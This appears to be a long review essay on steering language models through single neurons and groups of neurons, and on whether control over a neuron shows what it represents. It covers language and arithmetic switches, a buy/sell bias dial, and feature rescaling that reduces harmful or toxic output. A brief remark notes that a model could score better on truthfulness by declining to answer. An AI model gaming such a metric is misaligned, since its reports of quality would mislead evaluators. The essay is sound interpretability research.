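A slope predicts one token, but people who steer a model usually want to change a behaviour that spans many tokens, such as the language of its replies. Liu searched for neurons that switch a behaviour while the text stays coherent, and calls them controllers. Liu found candidates by comparing neurons' average activations on contrasting sets of prompts, then steered each one at increasing doses, as in the tests of when text collapses.

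### Chinese instead of English, multiplication instead of addition

One controller is a neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B. When asked in English what a computer is, the model normally answers in English, but steering this neuron makes it answer fluently in Chinese. Another is the arithmetic neuron mentioned earlier, in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Steering it changes the model's answer to "3 + 4 =" into a correct multiplication, "3 × 4 = 12".

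Liu states the thresholds as alignments with the write vector, and the table also converts them into relative doses.

| | Language neuron | Arithmetic neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment at which the behaviour switches | 0.32 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Relative dose at the switch | 0.34 | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| Alignment at which the text breaks down | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Relative dose at breakdown | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Tokens before the switch shows | 1 | 8 |
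| Random neurons that caused the switch | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The text stays coherent up to at least three times the switching dose. Subtracting either neuron's write vector causes the switch, but adding it doesn't.

The dose of the language neuron needed to switch the model to Chinese depends on how much text the model writes. At an alignment of 0.20, half of the prompts had switched after 96 tokens. At 0.28, this took a single token. Below about 0.18, the switch never happened. A short test would therefore give a higher threshold than a long one.

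With the arithmetic neuron, by contrast, no prompt switched within the first six tokens at any of 13 doses, and larger doses didn't speed up the switch. Liu concludes that the effect has to develop as the model writes. But the switch is scored by whether the product appears, and the model writes out the problem first, so the answer comes only around the eighth token. Part of the delay, perhaps most of it, may come from where the answer falls in the sentence.

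For each controller, Liu also steered ten random neurons from the same layer, chosen so that an equal activation shift gave a similar relative dose. The models kept writing fluent English or correct sums. This test shows that the switch isn't a common side effect of a large activation shift, but it doesn't show that a controller is unique, because zero out of ten is compatible with up to 28% of the layer's neurons having the same effect.

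The controllers also overrode the prompt. Qwen switched to Chinese on every prompt, even when instructed to answer only in English, and Llama multiplied even after worked examples of addition. Once the steering stopped, Llama mostly returned to adding, while Qwen mostly continued in Chinese. Liu traced this persistence to the text already written. Without steering, Qwen continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when given a Chinese opening and on none when given an English one.

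Some behaviours may have no single neuron that controls them. Liu looked for one that would make Llama-3.1-8B answer in JSON, a structured data format, first by steering 1,200 neurons and then by screening 57,344 for their effect on the opening token. Many made the model more likely to write an opening bracket, but none produced valid JSON on most prompts. A search for a neuron that reverses the order in which a model sorts a list also failed. The few reversed lists came from inputs that already started with their largest number, and many unrelated neurons had the same effect on those inputs.

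### Why the gradient missed them

Zhao and colleagues found that shifting the neurons with the steepest estimated slopes was the best way to raise an answer's probability. The same ranking would have put both controllers near the bottom. The arithmetic neuron came last of 61. The language neuron was in the lowest few percent, yet it switched all 12 test prompts.

According to Liu, a controller's write vector has almost no direct effect on the scores of the relevant tokens. Later layers respond to it only once the push is large enough, and then they respond strongly. An invented example compares such a neuron with one that has a steady effect. The numbers are the gap between the logits of a Chinese and an English first word, and the model answers in Chinese when the gap is above zero:

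| Alignment with the write vector | Gap with the controller | Gap with the steady neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| 0.1 | −7.98 | −7.5 |
| 0.2 | −7.4 | −7.0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −6.5 |
| 0.4 | +7.4 | −6.0 |
| 0.84 (text breaks down) | +8.0 | −3.8 |

At the start, the steady neuron's slope is about 200 times as steep as the other neuron's, so ranking by gradient puts it far higher. But shifting the steady neuron never makes the model switch before the text breaks down. A sweep over small shifts would show a straight line for both neurons and would not reveal the jump.

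Liu adds that a gradient favours neurons with long write vectors. If two write vectors point the same way and one is twice as long, the neuron with the longer vector has twice the slope per unit of activation, but it also breaks the text at half the shift. Dividing each slope by the length of the write vector would remove this bias, but it wouldn't help with a slope that is close to zero for other reasons.

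I think the explanation fits the language neuron better than the arithmetic one.

The language switch appears at the first token, so the gradient was computed for the right token and missed the neuron because the response to steering starts out flat. For the arithmetic neuron, the gradient may have been computed for the wrong token, since the choice between 7 and 12 isn't made at the first token. Liu also compared the log-probability of the whole product answer with that of the whole sum. The difference rose from −3.5 without steering to about −0.4 at the best dose, so the neuron clearly affects the answer itself. A gradient of this difference might have ranked the neuron much higher, but Liu limits the claim to next-token gradients and didn't test gradients over longer text. The paper also describes this neuron's write vector inconsistently, in one place as acting directly on the relevant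 scores and in another as avoiding them.

Curvature doesn't fully account for the switches either. If the slope were exactly zero and only the quadratic term mattered, pushing a neuron in either direction would have the same effect. Both neurons switch in only one direction, so a small slope or a higher-order term must also play a part. Liu's curvature scan also picked out Qwen neurons that did not work as controllers, even though some had up to six times the curvature of the Llama controller.

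Liu instead proposes that a neuron can control a behaviour if its switching dose is lower than the dose at which the text breaks down. Liu concedes that this rule is close to a definition. It becomes informative if researchers can forecast both doses before steering. Liu could forecast only the breakdown dose, using the model's weights and an ordinary run, and took a typical value for the type of behaviour as the switching dose.

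The forecast of whether control was possible was right for 11 of 15 other neurons, all linked to a different behaviour. Always predicting "possible" would have been right for ten. The forecast of the breakdown point was more useful, with an average error of 0.14 in alignment. One author at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, did all of this work, and the main examples are a handful of selected neurons.

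### A dial for buying and selling

Other researchers have looked for neurons with graded effects. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, asked five open models whether to buy or sell each of 427 stocks, giving them equal amounts of good and bad news about each company. Their bias score is

bias = (buy decisions − sell decisions) / (buy decisions + sell decisions)

A model that always buys scores +1, and one that buys and sells equally often scores 0. Qwen3-8B scored +0.575, meaning it bought about 79% of the time.

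To find candidates, they calculated the gradient of the gap between the "buy" and "sell" logits with respect to each neuron's activation, averaged it over the stocks and kept the neurons with the largest values. They then steered each candidate at a range of strengths on half of the stocks, calculated the shift needed to reach each of several target scores, and tested on the other half whether those shifts hit the targets. They chose the neuron with the smallest error as the model's "dial".

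| Model | Unsteered bias | Shift chosen for neutrality | Bias after the shift | Decisions changed | Range the dial can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.575 | −11.44 | −0.010 | 29.6% | −0.99 to +1.00 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.623 | −4.43 | −0.026 | 32.5% | −0.91 to +1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | +0.095 | +3.55 | +0.010 | 21.1% | −0.82 to +0.62 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.000 | 0 | 0.000 | 0% | −0.97 to +0.99 |
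| Mistral-24B | −0.029 | 0 | −0.029 | 0% | −1.00 to +1.00 |

In all five models, the bias rose or fell steadily with the shift. Each individual decision is either buy or sell and flips at its own threshold, but averaging thousands of them produces a smooth curve.

The last two columns also show that adjusting the neuron changes decisions less consistently in DeepSeek-R1-14B. Lowering the bias from 0.095 to 0.010 requires only about 4% of decisions to switch from buy to sell, yet 21% changed. Roughly 13% must have switched from buy to sell and 8% from sell to buy. In Qwen and Llama, nearly all the changes went in the intended direction. DeepSeek's model writes out long reasoning before it decides, and a small change early in that text may shift the decision in either direction.

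These decisions are probably easy to influence because the news is balanced, which gives the model little reason to prefer either answer. To test whether the dial makes the model ignore the news, Park and colleagues varied the mix from all bad to all good. Without steering, Qwen was evenly split only when the news was somewhat negative. With the dial at its neutral setting, it was evenly split when the news was balanced. Steering the neuron therefore shifted the threshold for buying, but the model remained just as sensitive to changes in the mix.

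The neuron isn't unique either. Four of Qwen's five best candidate neurons could each move the bias over the whole range from always selling to always buying. The shift that makes the model neutral also depends on the task. When Qwen had to search through earnings calls before deciding, this shift was −34.42, three times as large as before.

Side effects on other abilities were small. Park and colleagues ran seven benchmarks on each model at three settings, and no decline was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The largest decline was 1.6 percentage points. But the settings were moderate, with target scores of −0.3, 0 and +0.3. In addition, 14 of the 105 comparisons involved no steering because Gemma and Mistral were already neutral.

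Prompt instructions were less reliable. Telling Mistral that it had no strong tendency and should weigh the evidence evenly made it buy every time. The dial came closest to neutral in four of the five models, but in two of those it was turned off. Park and colleagues had tuned the dial separately for each model, but not the prompts. Two methods that steer along whole directions in the residual stream gave similarly steady control, with a few significant declines in ability (four out of 105 for one method and two out of 105 for the other).

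The dial did have a clear advantage in long prompts. Park and colleagues first matched it to an instruction that made Qwen equally pessimistic. As they lengthened the prompt from about 550 to 16,000 tokens, the instruction's effect faded while the dial's held steady. The dial adds the same shift at every token, so unrelated text can't dilute its effect in the same way.

### A neuron that makes a character distant

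Investment decisions have two possible answers, which makes them easy to count. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, tried to control something vaguer, how warm or guarded a fictional character is in text messages. They set the activation shift with a formula:

activation shift = d × m / (length of write vector)

Here m is the typical length of the residual stream after that layer, measured once on a fixed passage, and d is the dose. If m is 60 and the write vector has length 1.5, a dose of 0.3 means a shift of 12, which adds a vector of length 18, or 30% of m. This dose is essentially the same as Liu's, except that Liu measures the residual stream on different text.

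They first tried four neurons from a public catalogue of single-neuron recipes, and all four failed. One, labelled "Partner", made the character insert the word "partner" without changing its attitude, and another produced repetitive nonsense. They then wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, ran Qwen3.5-4B on all 16 replies, and ranked neurons by the average difference in activation between the two kinds of reply, in units of dose. After some trial and error with the examples and doses, they chose neuron 7515 in layer 9.

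In the final test, three language models rated how distant the character was on a scale from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back), without knowing which replies came from a steered model. Each condition had 27 replies.

| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Three random neurons, dose 0.3 | 1.50 to 1.83 | 1.29 to 2.00 | 1.17 to 1.71 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
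| Neuron 7515, dose 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

Random neurons also made the character more distant. For rater B, the strongest random neuron produced almost half the increase that neuron 7515 did, so part of the effect seems to come from any push of this size and the rest from neuron 7515 specifically.

In conversations where the dose alternated between +0.3 and −0.3, rater A judged that the character's tone moved as planned at 21 of 24 switches, compared with seven for a random neuron on the same schedule. The negative dose returned the character to about its unsteered warmth but made it no warmer, perhaps because the unsteered character was already near the warm end of the scale.

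Steering made the character's answers worse. When asked for 9 times 6, the character sometimes replied "Who cares about math", and at a dose of 0.3 it answered correctly in only one of three attempts, compared with all three without steering. Ratings of coherence fell from about 4.9 to between 4.2 and 4.6. When the model acted as an ordinary assistant, without the character, steering barely changed the quality of its answers.

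At a dose of 0.5, the replies became vaguer instead of colder. Liu's random neurons made the same model's text collapse only at an average dose of 1.65. Liu's measure catches repetition, while raters also notice off-topic or empty replies, so a steered model can become noticeably worse at doses well below those that make its text collapse.

A person compared pairs of replies without knowing which were steered. They judged many pairs to be about equally distant, but when they saw a difference, they chose the steered reply as the more distant one. Chawla and Dhiman didn't compare steering the neuron with using a prompt that asks for a distant character.

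### Changing many neurons a little

Some behaviours may depend on groups of neurons too large to find by testing neurons one at a time. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looked for neurons whose activations were distinctly higher on feminine, masculine or gender-neutral sentences. On the paper's larger dataset, most of these neurons were in the first three layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

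They then switched off the neurons for two of the three forms and asked each model to rewrite sentences in the third. The effect on word choice was small. When Qwen rewrote sentences in the feminine form, the share of feminine words rose by 0.17 percentage points, or about one extra word in every 30 sentences of 20 words. The largest increase was 0.89 points, for feminine words in Llama. Two earlier methods of choosing neurons caused larger changes, but often in the wrong direction.

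Human ratings showed a stronger effect than the word counts. Two annotators judged that 85% and 87% of the ordinary rewrites had the intended gender, compared with 99% and 94% with the neurons switched off. They disagreed about whether the steering altered the meaning. The ratings are hard to reconcile with the word counts. If ten more sentences in every hundred had the intended gender, with two gendered words each, the share of such words would rise by about one percentage point, which is more than it rose in any of the tests. In both measurements the prompt had most of the effect, since it had already asked for the rewrite.

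In *CANS*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) rescaled all the feed-forward neurons in a model at once. In sample responses, they marked the words that show a behaviour, such as an insult or the correct part of an answer. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of those words' log-probability and summed the products over all tokens. The result, g, estimates how much the neuron contributes to the marked words.

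A second quantity, F, estimates how much scaling the neuron would disturb the model's ordinary writing. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of ordinary text with respect to the scaling factor. The factor for each neuron is then

scaling factor = 1 + c × g / (F + λ)

where c sets the overall strength and λ prevents extreme values when F is tiny. Suppose two neurons both have a g of 0.02, one with an F of 0.01 and the other with an F of 0.19. If λ is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the factors are 1.5 and 1.05. Both neurons help equally, but the method leaves the second almost unchanged because ordinary text depends on it.

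Wu and colleagues tested how much the cost estimate matters by comparing this method with a simpler one that scales only the 1,000 or 8,000 neurons with the largest gradients, all by the same factor. The table shows how often the unwanted behaviour occurred and the change in average score on three general benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Behaviour and model | Unmodified | Gradient only | With cost estimate | Change in ability: gradient only | Change in ability: with cost estimate |
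|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, Llama-3-8B | 14.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% | −8.6 | −3.6 |
| Harmful answers, Qwen3-4B | 15.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% | −2.9 | −1.1 |
| Toxic text, Llama-2-7B | 37.3% | 17.0% | 16.5% | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Toxic text, Qwen3-4B | 19.2% | 4.3% | 1.0% | −1.7 | +0.5 |
| False answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 3.3% | 0.8% | −4.3 | −0.1 |
| False answers, Qwen3-4B | 32.5% | 30.0% | 29.8% | −0.4 | +0.1 |

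In most of these tests, the gradient alone was enough to find neurons that change the behaviour. The cost estimate mainly protected the model's other abilities. The figures somewhat overstate the effect because they come from the strength that worked best on the test questions. A model could also reduce its false answers by declining to answer, since the score counts only whether an answer is truthful and the sample responses that Wu and colleagues promoted include "I don't know".

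### When a gradient is a good guide

Wu and colleagues tested the gradient's predictions by halving the activations of sets of 8,000 neurons and comparing the predicted change in the log-probability of toxic words with the actual change. Nearly all predictions were within 20%. The gradient, which had not identified Liu's switches, was therefore quite accurate when thousands of neurons were changed moderately at once.

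Part of the reason is that spreading a change across many neurons can reduce the quadratic error. Suppose a behaviour requires a score to rise by 1, and each neuron has a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.01. A single neuron would have to shift by 10, and the quadratic term would add 0.5, an error of half the intended change. If 100 neurons shift by 0.1 each, their quadratic terms add only 0.005 in total. But 100 neurons also form 4,950 pairs, and if every pair interacts with a strength of 0.01 in the same direction, the interactions add 0.495, which brings the total error back to 0.5. If the interactions have random signs, they mostly cancel and add about 0.007. The accuracy that Wu and colleagues found suggests that the interactions in their test were weak or largely cancelled.

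Their intervention was also gentler than a fixed shift. Halving an activation leaves it between zero and its usual value, whereas Liu's controllers needed a vector about a third as long as the residual stream. They took the gradient over the words that show the behaviour, wherever they occur in the response, instead of over the next token alone.

Gradients can also be useful for single neurons. Park and colleagues used them to find candidate neurons for a decision that the model makes in one word, with evidence so balanced that the options are nearly tied. A small push in the right direction is then enough to change the answer, and the gradient measures the effect of a small push. A push on the language neuron had to overcome a strong preference for English, and the gradient at the starting point was a poor guide to the effect of a large push.

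Overlooking one powerful switch also does little harm to a method that rescales thousands of neurons, as long as it finds enough helpful ones, but a search for a single controller fails if the ranking overlooks it. Nobody seems to have tried both approaches on the same behaviour. Liu's arithmetic switch would be a good test case. Researchers could mark the product as the target words, compute the gradient over the whole answer, and check whether the neuron in layer 19 still ranks last.

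## When control over the output and representation come apart

Steering one neuron in Qwen3-4B makes the model answer English questions in Chinese. This does not by itself show that the neuron represents Chinese, or even the decision to write in it. To conclude that it does, we would have to assume that if changing a neuron changes X, the neuron represents X. Zhao and colleagues make the same kind of inference when they argue that neurons' slopes capture a model's knowledge and skills.

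### Why control looks like good evidence

Changing a neuron's activation shows whether later layers respond to it, which studying the texts that activate it does not. A neuron that activates on French text may represent that the text is French, or it may just respond to accented letters. Even if it represents the language, later layers may ignore it. If later layers do respond to the change, their response grows in proportion to it, and other outputs stay the same, coincidence becomes an unlikely explanation.

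*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops this reasoning furthest. It starts from a common view in philosophy that an internal state gets its meaning from its causal role, that is, from what causes it and what it causes. In the paper's example, a child or a neural network sees two pairs of pictures and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. One algorithm for this task checks each pair and then compares the results. On this account, part of a network represents "the second pair matches" if it plays the role of the second check. The pictures must give it the right value, and replacing that value must change the answer as the algorithm predicts.

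This is much stricter than having an effect on the output. Imagine that neuron A carries the result of the second check, while neuron B merely makes the word "yes" likelier. An experimenter sets each to a high value, which for neuron A means "the second pair matches":

| First pair | Second pair | Right answer | After raising neuron A | After raising neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
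| Matches | Differs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Differs | Matches | No | No | Yes |
| Differs | Differs | Yes | No | Yes |

When only the first pair matches, raising neuron A has the same effect as raising neuron B, so testing only such questions couldn't distinguish them. When neither pair matches, raising neuron A changes the answer to "no", while raising neuron B leaves it at "yes". A neuron that represents an intermediate result can therefore have a positive slope for a word on one prompt and a negative slope on another.

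Researchers usually run this test by replacing the activations in part of the network with those from a different input. Yavuz's resampling does this for single neurons, and it keeps each activation within the range that real inputs produce.

Geiger and colleagues also describe a limit to the argument. If researchers may match a network's states to an algorithm's variables in any way they like, then practically every network that solves a task counts as implementing every algorithm for it, as Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025. A claim about one neuron avoids this problem because it matches one number to one variable, but such a simple match often doesn't exist. In a network trained on the picture task, researchers failed to match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons, but succeeded in matching them to directions across many neurons after rotating the space of activations. Geiger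 and colleagues conclude that causal role is not enough when an explanation has to predict what a system will do on new inputs.

The inference looks sound for at least one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. On prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city, Arora and colleagues picked the neuron with the largest estimated effect among those that prepare the model to name a capital. An automatic description of the texts that activate it mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Multiplying its activation by factors from 0 to 2 was enough to make the model's top answer the state ("Texas") instead of the capital ("Austin") in most examples. The neuron's inputs and its effect both concern capitals, and steering never raised its activation above twice the usual level on the prompt.

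### Nearly every neuron affects nearly every token

Most slopes lack such support. Llama2-7B has 352,256 neurons and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each prompt has about 11 billion combinations of neuron and token. Practically all of them have a nonzero slope, because a neuron's write vector is almost never at exactly right angles to a token's stored vector, and later layers add their own effects. If a nonzero slope were enough to show that a neuron represents a token, practically every neuron would represent practically every token.

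The evidence that a neuron represents a token has to come from the size of the effect, its specificity and a comparison with random neurons. Even a large effect can mislead when the neuron was found by a search. If no neuron represented "Tokyo" and the slopes for this token were normally distributed noise, the steepest of 352,256 slopes would still lie nearly five standard deviations from the average. That neuron would look special next to a handful of random neurons. A fairer comparison is to repeat the whole search for a meaningless target and check how steep the steepest slope is. Another is to test the selected neuron on prompts not used in the search.

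Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that searching for selective neurons can inflate their measured selectivity. They looked for feed-forward neurons that activate selectively on a concept and scored each by d′, the gap between its average activation with and without the concept, measured in standard deviations. In one representative model, the chosen neurons scored about 6 on the sentences used to choose them and about 2 on new ones. For several concepts, the score on new sentences was below the level that made-up concepts reached.

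Specificity is harder to check because a behaviour usually correlates with something simpler. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) raises this problem for steering models towards risk. In many games, taking a risk means choosing a larger quantity, so a direction that seems to represent risk-taking may partly represent a preference for large numbers.

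The study therefore tests how much its steering effects depend on such cues. One could also reword the game so that the player names the amount to keep instead of the amount to bet. Steering along a direction for risk should then make the number smaller, while steering along a direction for large numbers should still make it larger.

Similar doubts apply to knowledge neurons. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar in BERT. They found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". The method that supposedly locates facts locates grammatical number just as readily. The small number of neurons is also partly a result of the procedure, which adjusts its threshold until between two and five neurons remain.

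Suppressing or boosting the neurons shifted the probabilities but had little effect on which answer the model preferred. This is roughly what earlier results imply. Dai and colleagues cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, which would lower an answer from 60% to about 43%, still far ahead of a closest rival that started at 10%.

Niu and colleagues propose two further tests for any edit meant to change a fact. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. And a model that has learned that a dentist treats toothache should give the same answer for tooth pain. ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of a feed-forward block, failed both tests. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. The first test supports this less clearly than the second,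 because a model might store the two directions of a fact in separate places, in which case editing one would not change the other.

### Information that steering does not reach

A model can also carry information that has no visible effect when researchers steer with it. Behavioural economists have found that people tend to take more risks after a loss that exists only on paper, and fewer after a loss they have settled. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) examines whether Gemma 3 4B tracks this difference and whether it affects the model's bets.

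They averaged the difference in the residual stream at layer 18 between settled and paper outcomes across 756 matched pairs of prompts to get a direction. Projecting new prompts onto this direction separated the two kinds of outcome, though less clearly on prompts that asked for a bet. They then added the direction at the last token, at strengths from −50 to +150, while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs at every strength, including the negative one, and the median change was always zero.

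This null result is less conclusive than it looks because the steering may have been too weak. As a check, Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled or on paper. Steering at a strength of +100 raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, although half of the outcomes were settled. The steering therefore barely changed the judgement that the direction was supposed to encode. The number of usable answers also stayed between 473 and 483 out of 648 at every strength, so even the strongest steering hardly disrupted the model.

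The other evidence doesn't depend on the dose. The model wagered 84 francs more for each standard deviation increase in a prompt's projection onto the direction, but the difference shrank to 5 francs after controls for the topic, the amount and other features of the prompt. Within matched pairs, the differences in projection and wager had a correlation of only 0.07. In ordinary use, this signal seems to have little effect on the model's bets.

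The layer may matter as well. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compares reading and steering emotions in three models that process text, images and sound. The layer where a probe reads the emotion best varied across nearly the whole depth of the networks, while the layer where steering worked best was much more stable. Measured against random directions, the effect differed about 26-fold between the two layers. The proposed explanation is that steering needs both a readable signal and enough flexibility in later layers. Late in a model, the emotion may still be readable after the choice of words is nearly settled. Failure to steer at one layer is therefore weak evidence that steering would fail at others.

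### Selective neurons that a network can do without

Researchers had already found the same gap in image classifiers. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compares a unit's selectivity, or how much more strongly it responds to one class of image than to others, with the damage from removing it. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, removing more selective units tended to do less damage (correlation −0.428). This negative relationship came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed none.

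*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a later replication that confirmed the result for single units but found the opposite when researchers removed many units cumulatively, perhaps because other units can compensate for the loss of one. Another experiment found that removing units selective for the orientation of edges did more harm than removing less selective ones. Removing units also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective ones, so Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and that lowering it made them more robust to naturalistic corruptions of the images.

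Antverg and Belinkov extended the comparison to language. They ranked the 768 entries of a word's vector in two multilingual models by their importance for properties such as number and tense, across nine languages. Two rankings came from trained probes. The third, called Probeless, ranked entries without a probe, by how much their average value differed between, for example, singular and plural words.

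Antverg and Belinkov found that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it ranks neurons. In some of their 156 test settings, a strong probe given neurons in reversed order beat a weaker probe given its own top-ranked neurons. Probeless, which ranks neurons without a probe, didn't excel when they judged rankings by probe accuracy. But when they changed the top-ranked neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions, the neurons Probeless picked were used more by the model than those either probe picked.

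Liu's search for controllers relies on the difference in average activation between contrasting prompts. Neurons whose averages differ most may be good candidates for control because ordinary text already changes their activation. But a probe can use a tiny, consistent difference that doesn't affect later layers.

### Control through states the model never enters

Steering can also have an effect by putting a model into a state that no text would produce, as the lower half of the sweeps in BERT did. In gated models, the relevant limit is the range of activations a neuron reaches on real text.

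Liu reports that the write vectors of the two controllers described earlier have close to zero alignment with the residual stream on ordinary text, while the switch to Chinese or to multiplication requires an alignment of about 0.3. A neuron's own activation normally contributes little compared with the length of the residual stream. So Liu shows the effect of a push far larger than ordinary text seems to give.

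Liu concludes that "[a] single neuron does not compute the behavior it controls." On this view, Qwen already has the machinery for writing Chinese, and the neuron makes the model use it. Liu argues that if the neuron computed a weak version of the behaviour itself, small doses should visibly affect the next token, and the write vector should point towards the relevant outputs. The language neuron is consistent with this view, since its gradient ranked near the bottom. Liu calls the arithmetic neuron a partial exception because it does write towards the relevant outputs.

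A neuron that only selects a behaviour could still represent something, just as the position of a light switch shows whether someone wants the light on. The neuron might represent the choice of language without containing any Chinese. Liu's method supports this, because it found the controllers by comparing activations on contrasting prompts, so their activations must differ at least somewhat between the conditions. A more direct test would record the neuron's activation when Qwen answers a Chinese question and give it that value on an English one. If the model kept writing English, the neuron's ordinary activation would not be what makes the model choose Chinese.

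### When removing a neuron understates its part

Later layers can compensate for the removal of a neuron, which complicates what seems to be the natural check on steering. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) lists it among the ways in which late attention heads and feed-forward blocks compete with, make up for or suppress earlier signals. In self-repair, other components change their output in response to the removal, unlike the redundant voting in the group of "an" neurons, where the other neurons could have carried the prediction with their output unchanged.

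An invented neuron shows how this affects the measurements. The neuron adds 1.0 to the logit of "Tokyo" through its direct route, and a later attention head adds support for "Tokyo" only when other support is weak:

| Intervention | Direct change | Change in the later head | Total change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the neuron | −1.0 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Double its activation | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |

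The neuron ordinarily supplies most of the support for the answer, but the model can do without it. Removing the neuron has little effect on the answer, while doubling it has a large effect. Both measurements are correct, but either one alone would give the wrong idea of how much the answer depends on the neuron.

Compensation can also make the slope small even when the neuron's direct contribution is large. If the later head reduced its support by 0.8 logits for every logit the neuron added, the sweep would still give a straight line, but with a fifth of the neuron's direct slope.

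### The same code with opposite effects

Neuron A in the picture task had a fixed meaning, but its slope changed sign. Shu found this kind of reversal in groups of units in real networks. In each experiment, a small edit to the input, such as a change to the background texture of a photograph, changes many hidden units. The edit's effect on a chosen output is the sum of the units' contributions, some positive and some negative. If one group contributes +3 and another −2, the net effect is +1. Weakening the negative group's response by 10% raises the net effect to +1.2, so reducing some units' responses increases the edit's effect on the output.

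Shu tested this prediction on a vision transformer, an image classifier with the same basic design as a language model. After choosing groups of 384 units on one set of images, Shu weakened their response to a background edit by 10% on 264 new images. The table shows how this changed the average effect of the edit on two outputs, each the gap between the logits of two classes, in hundred-thousandths of a logit:

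| Group weakened | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +19.25 | −10.90 |
| Group 2 | −7.64 | +40.50 |

Both outputs came from the same run of the network, so the units' activations were identical. Group 1 had been reducing the background's effect on one output and increasing it on the other. The changes are tiny, but the pattern reverses cleanly between the groups.

Qwen2.5 showed a related reversal. When Shu changed only how the prompt presented the question, keeping the weights, the two possible answers ("red" and "blue") and the edit to the model's internal state the same, the average effect went from +0.0065 logits to −0.0018. Several separate blocks of hidden units also contained information about the edited relation, so a probe that reads it from one block hasn't found its only location.

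Zhao and colleagues note that a neuron's slope varies between prompts, which limits the use of slopes for changing a skill as a whole. Shu's results show that this variation doesn't have to mean the neuron represents something different in each prompt, since later layers may respond to the same signal in opposite ways. For the same reason, a slope alone can't identify the signal.

### Describing a neuron by what it does

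If the texts that activate a neuron can disagree with its effects, a description of the neuron should include both. Neuroscientists call what drives a cell its receptive field, and what it does to the cells downstream its projective field. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to ResNet-50, an image classifier. It records each unit's contribution, which combines the unit's activation with its effect on the model's top answer, rather than the activation itself. A very active unit can have a negative contribution because it counts against that answer.

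Melander and colleagues grouped channels (sets of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image) by their patterns of contribution and, separately, by their patterns of activation. The groups based on contribution matched the image classes better, especially in the middle layers. They also gave better control, since removing fewer channels was enough to make the network fail on a class. For the "black widow" class, removing 2% of the relevant channels greatly reduced accuracy and left a comparison class largely unaffected.

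Units chosen for their effect on the output unsurprisingly have a larger effect on it. The images for the removal test also came from the same 50,000 that had supplied the contributions, which may favour the method a little. The match with classes is more informative, because the channels' effects sorted images into meaningful categories better than their activations did, even though the method had no access to class labels.

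A neuron's vocabulary projection describes part of what the neuron affects (its projective field) but not what activates it (its receptive field). Explaining neuron 9005 in Gemma-2-2B required both.

### How the choice of dose can create a trend

The units of the intervention are another source of error when comparing models. Wu, Zhao and Chen tested steering towards concepts such as Paris in models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They first steered with the raw difference between average activations, using a fixed multiplier and a fixed layer, and measured the probability of the target word. In five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the effect grew steadily with size, which made larger models seem easier to steer.

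The same multiplier produced an added vector between 12% and 27% as long as the residual stream, depending on the model, with no clear relationship to model size. The researchers then expressed steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length, chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts, and tested them on others. A concept passed only if steering towards it favoured its words over those of a control concept, steering towards the control did the reverse, and random directions did neither. Pass rates in the five models were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%, with no significant trend.

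The dose wasn't solely responsible. The trend also lost significance when they kept the raw doses and the fixed layer but measured the target word against a control word. With five models, the lack of a significant trend is weak evidence that there is none. The estimated effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in size, or about 1.4 from the smallest model to the largest. The 95% confidence interval was −0.11 to +0.73 per doubling, so a moderate increase remains possible.

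The audit also found that clamping the neurons most selective for a concept made the text worse without producing the concept, although a direction across many neurons did produce it. The shape of neurons' responses to numbers depended on how the researchers selected the neurons. Ranking neurons by linear correlation with the size of a number returned only neurons whose activation rose or fell steadily. A criterion that allowed for curves also found neurons that peak at a particular size, in every model.

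### Five tests for a neuron

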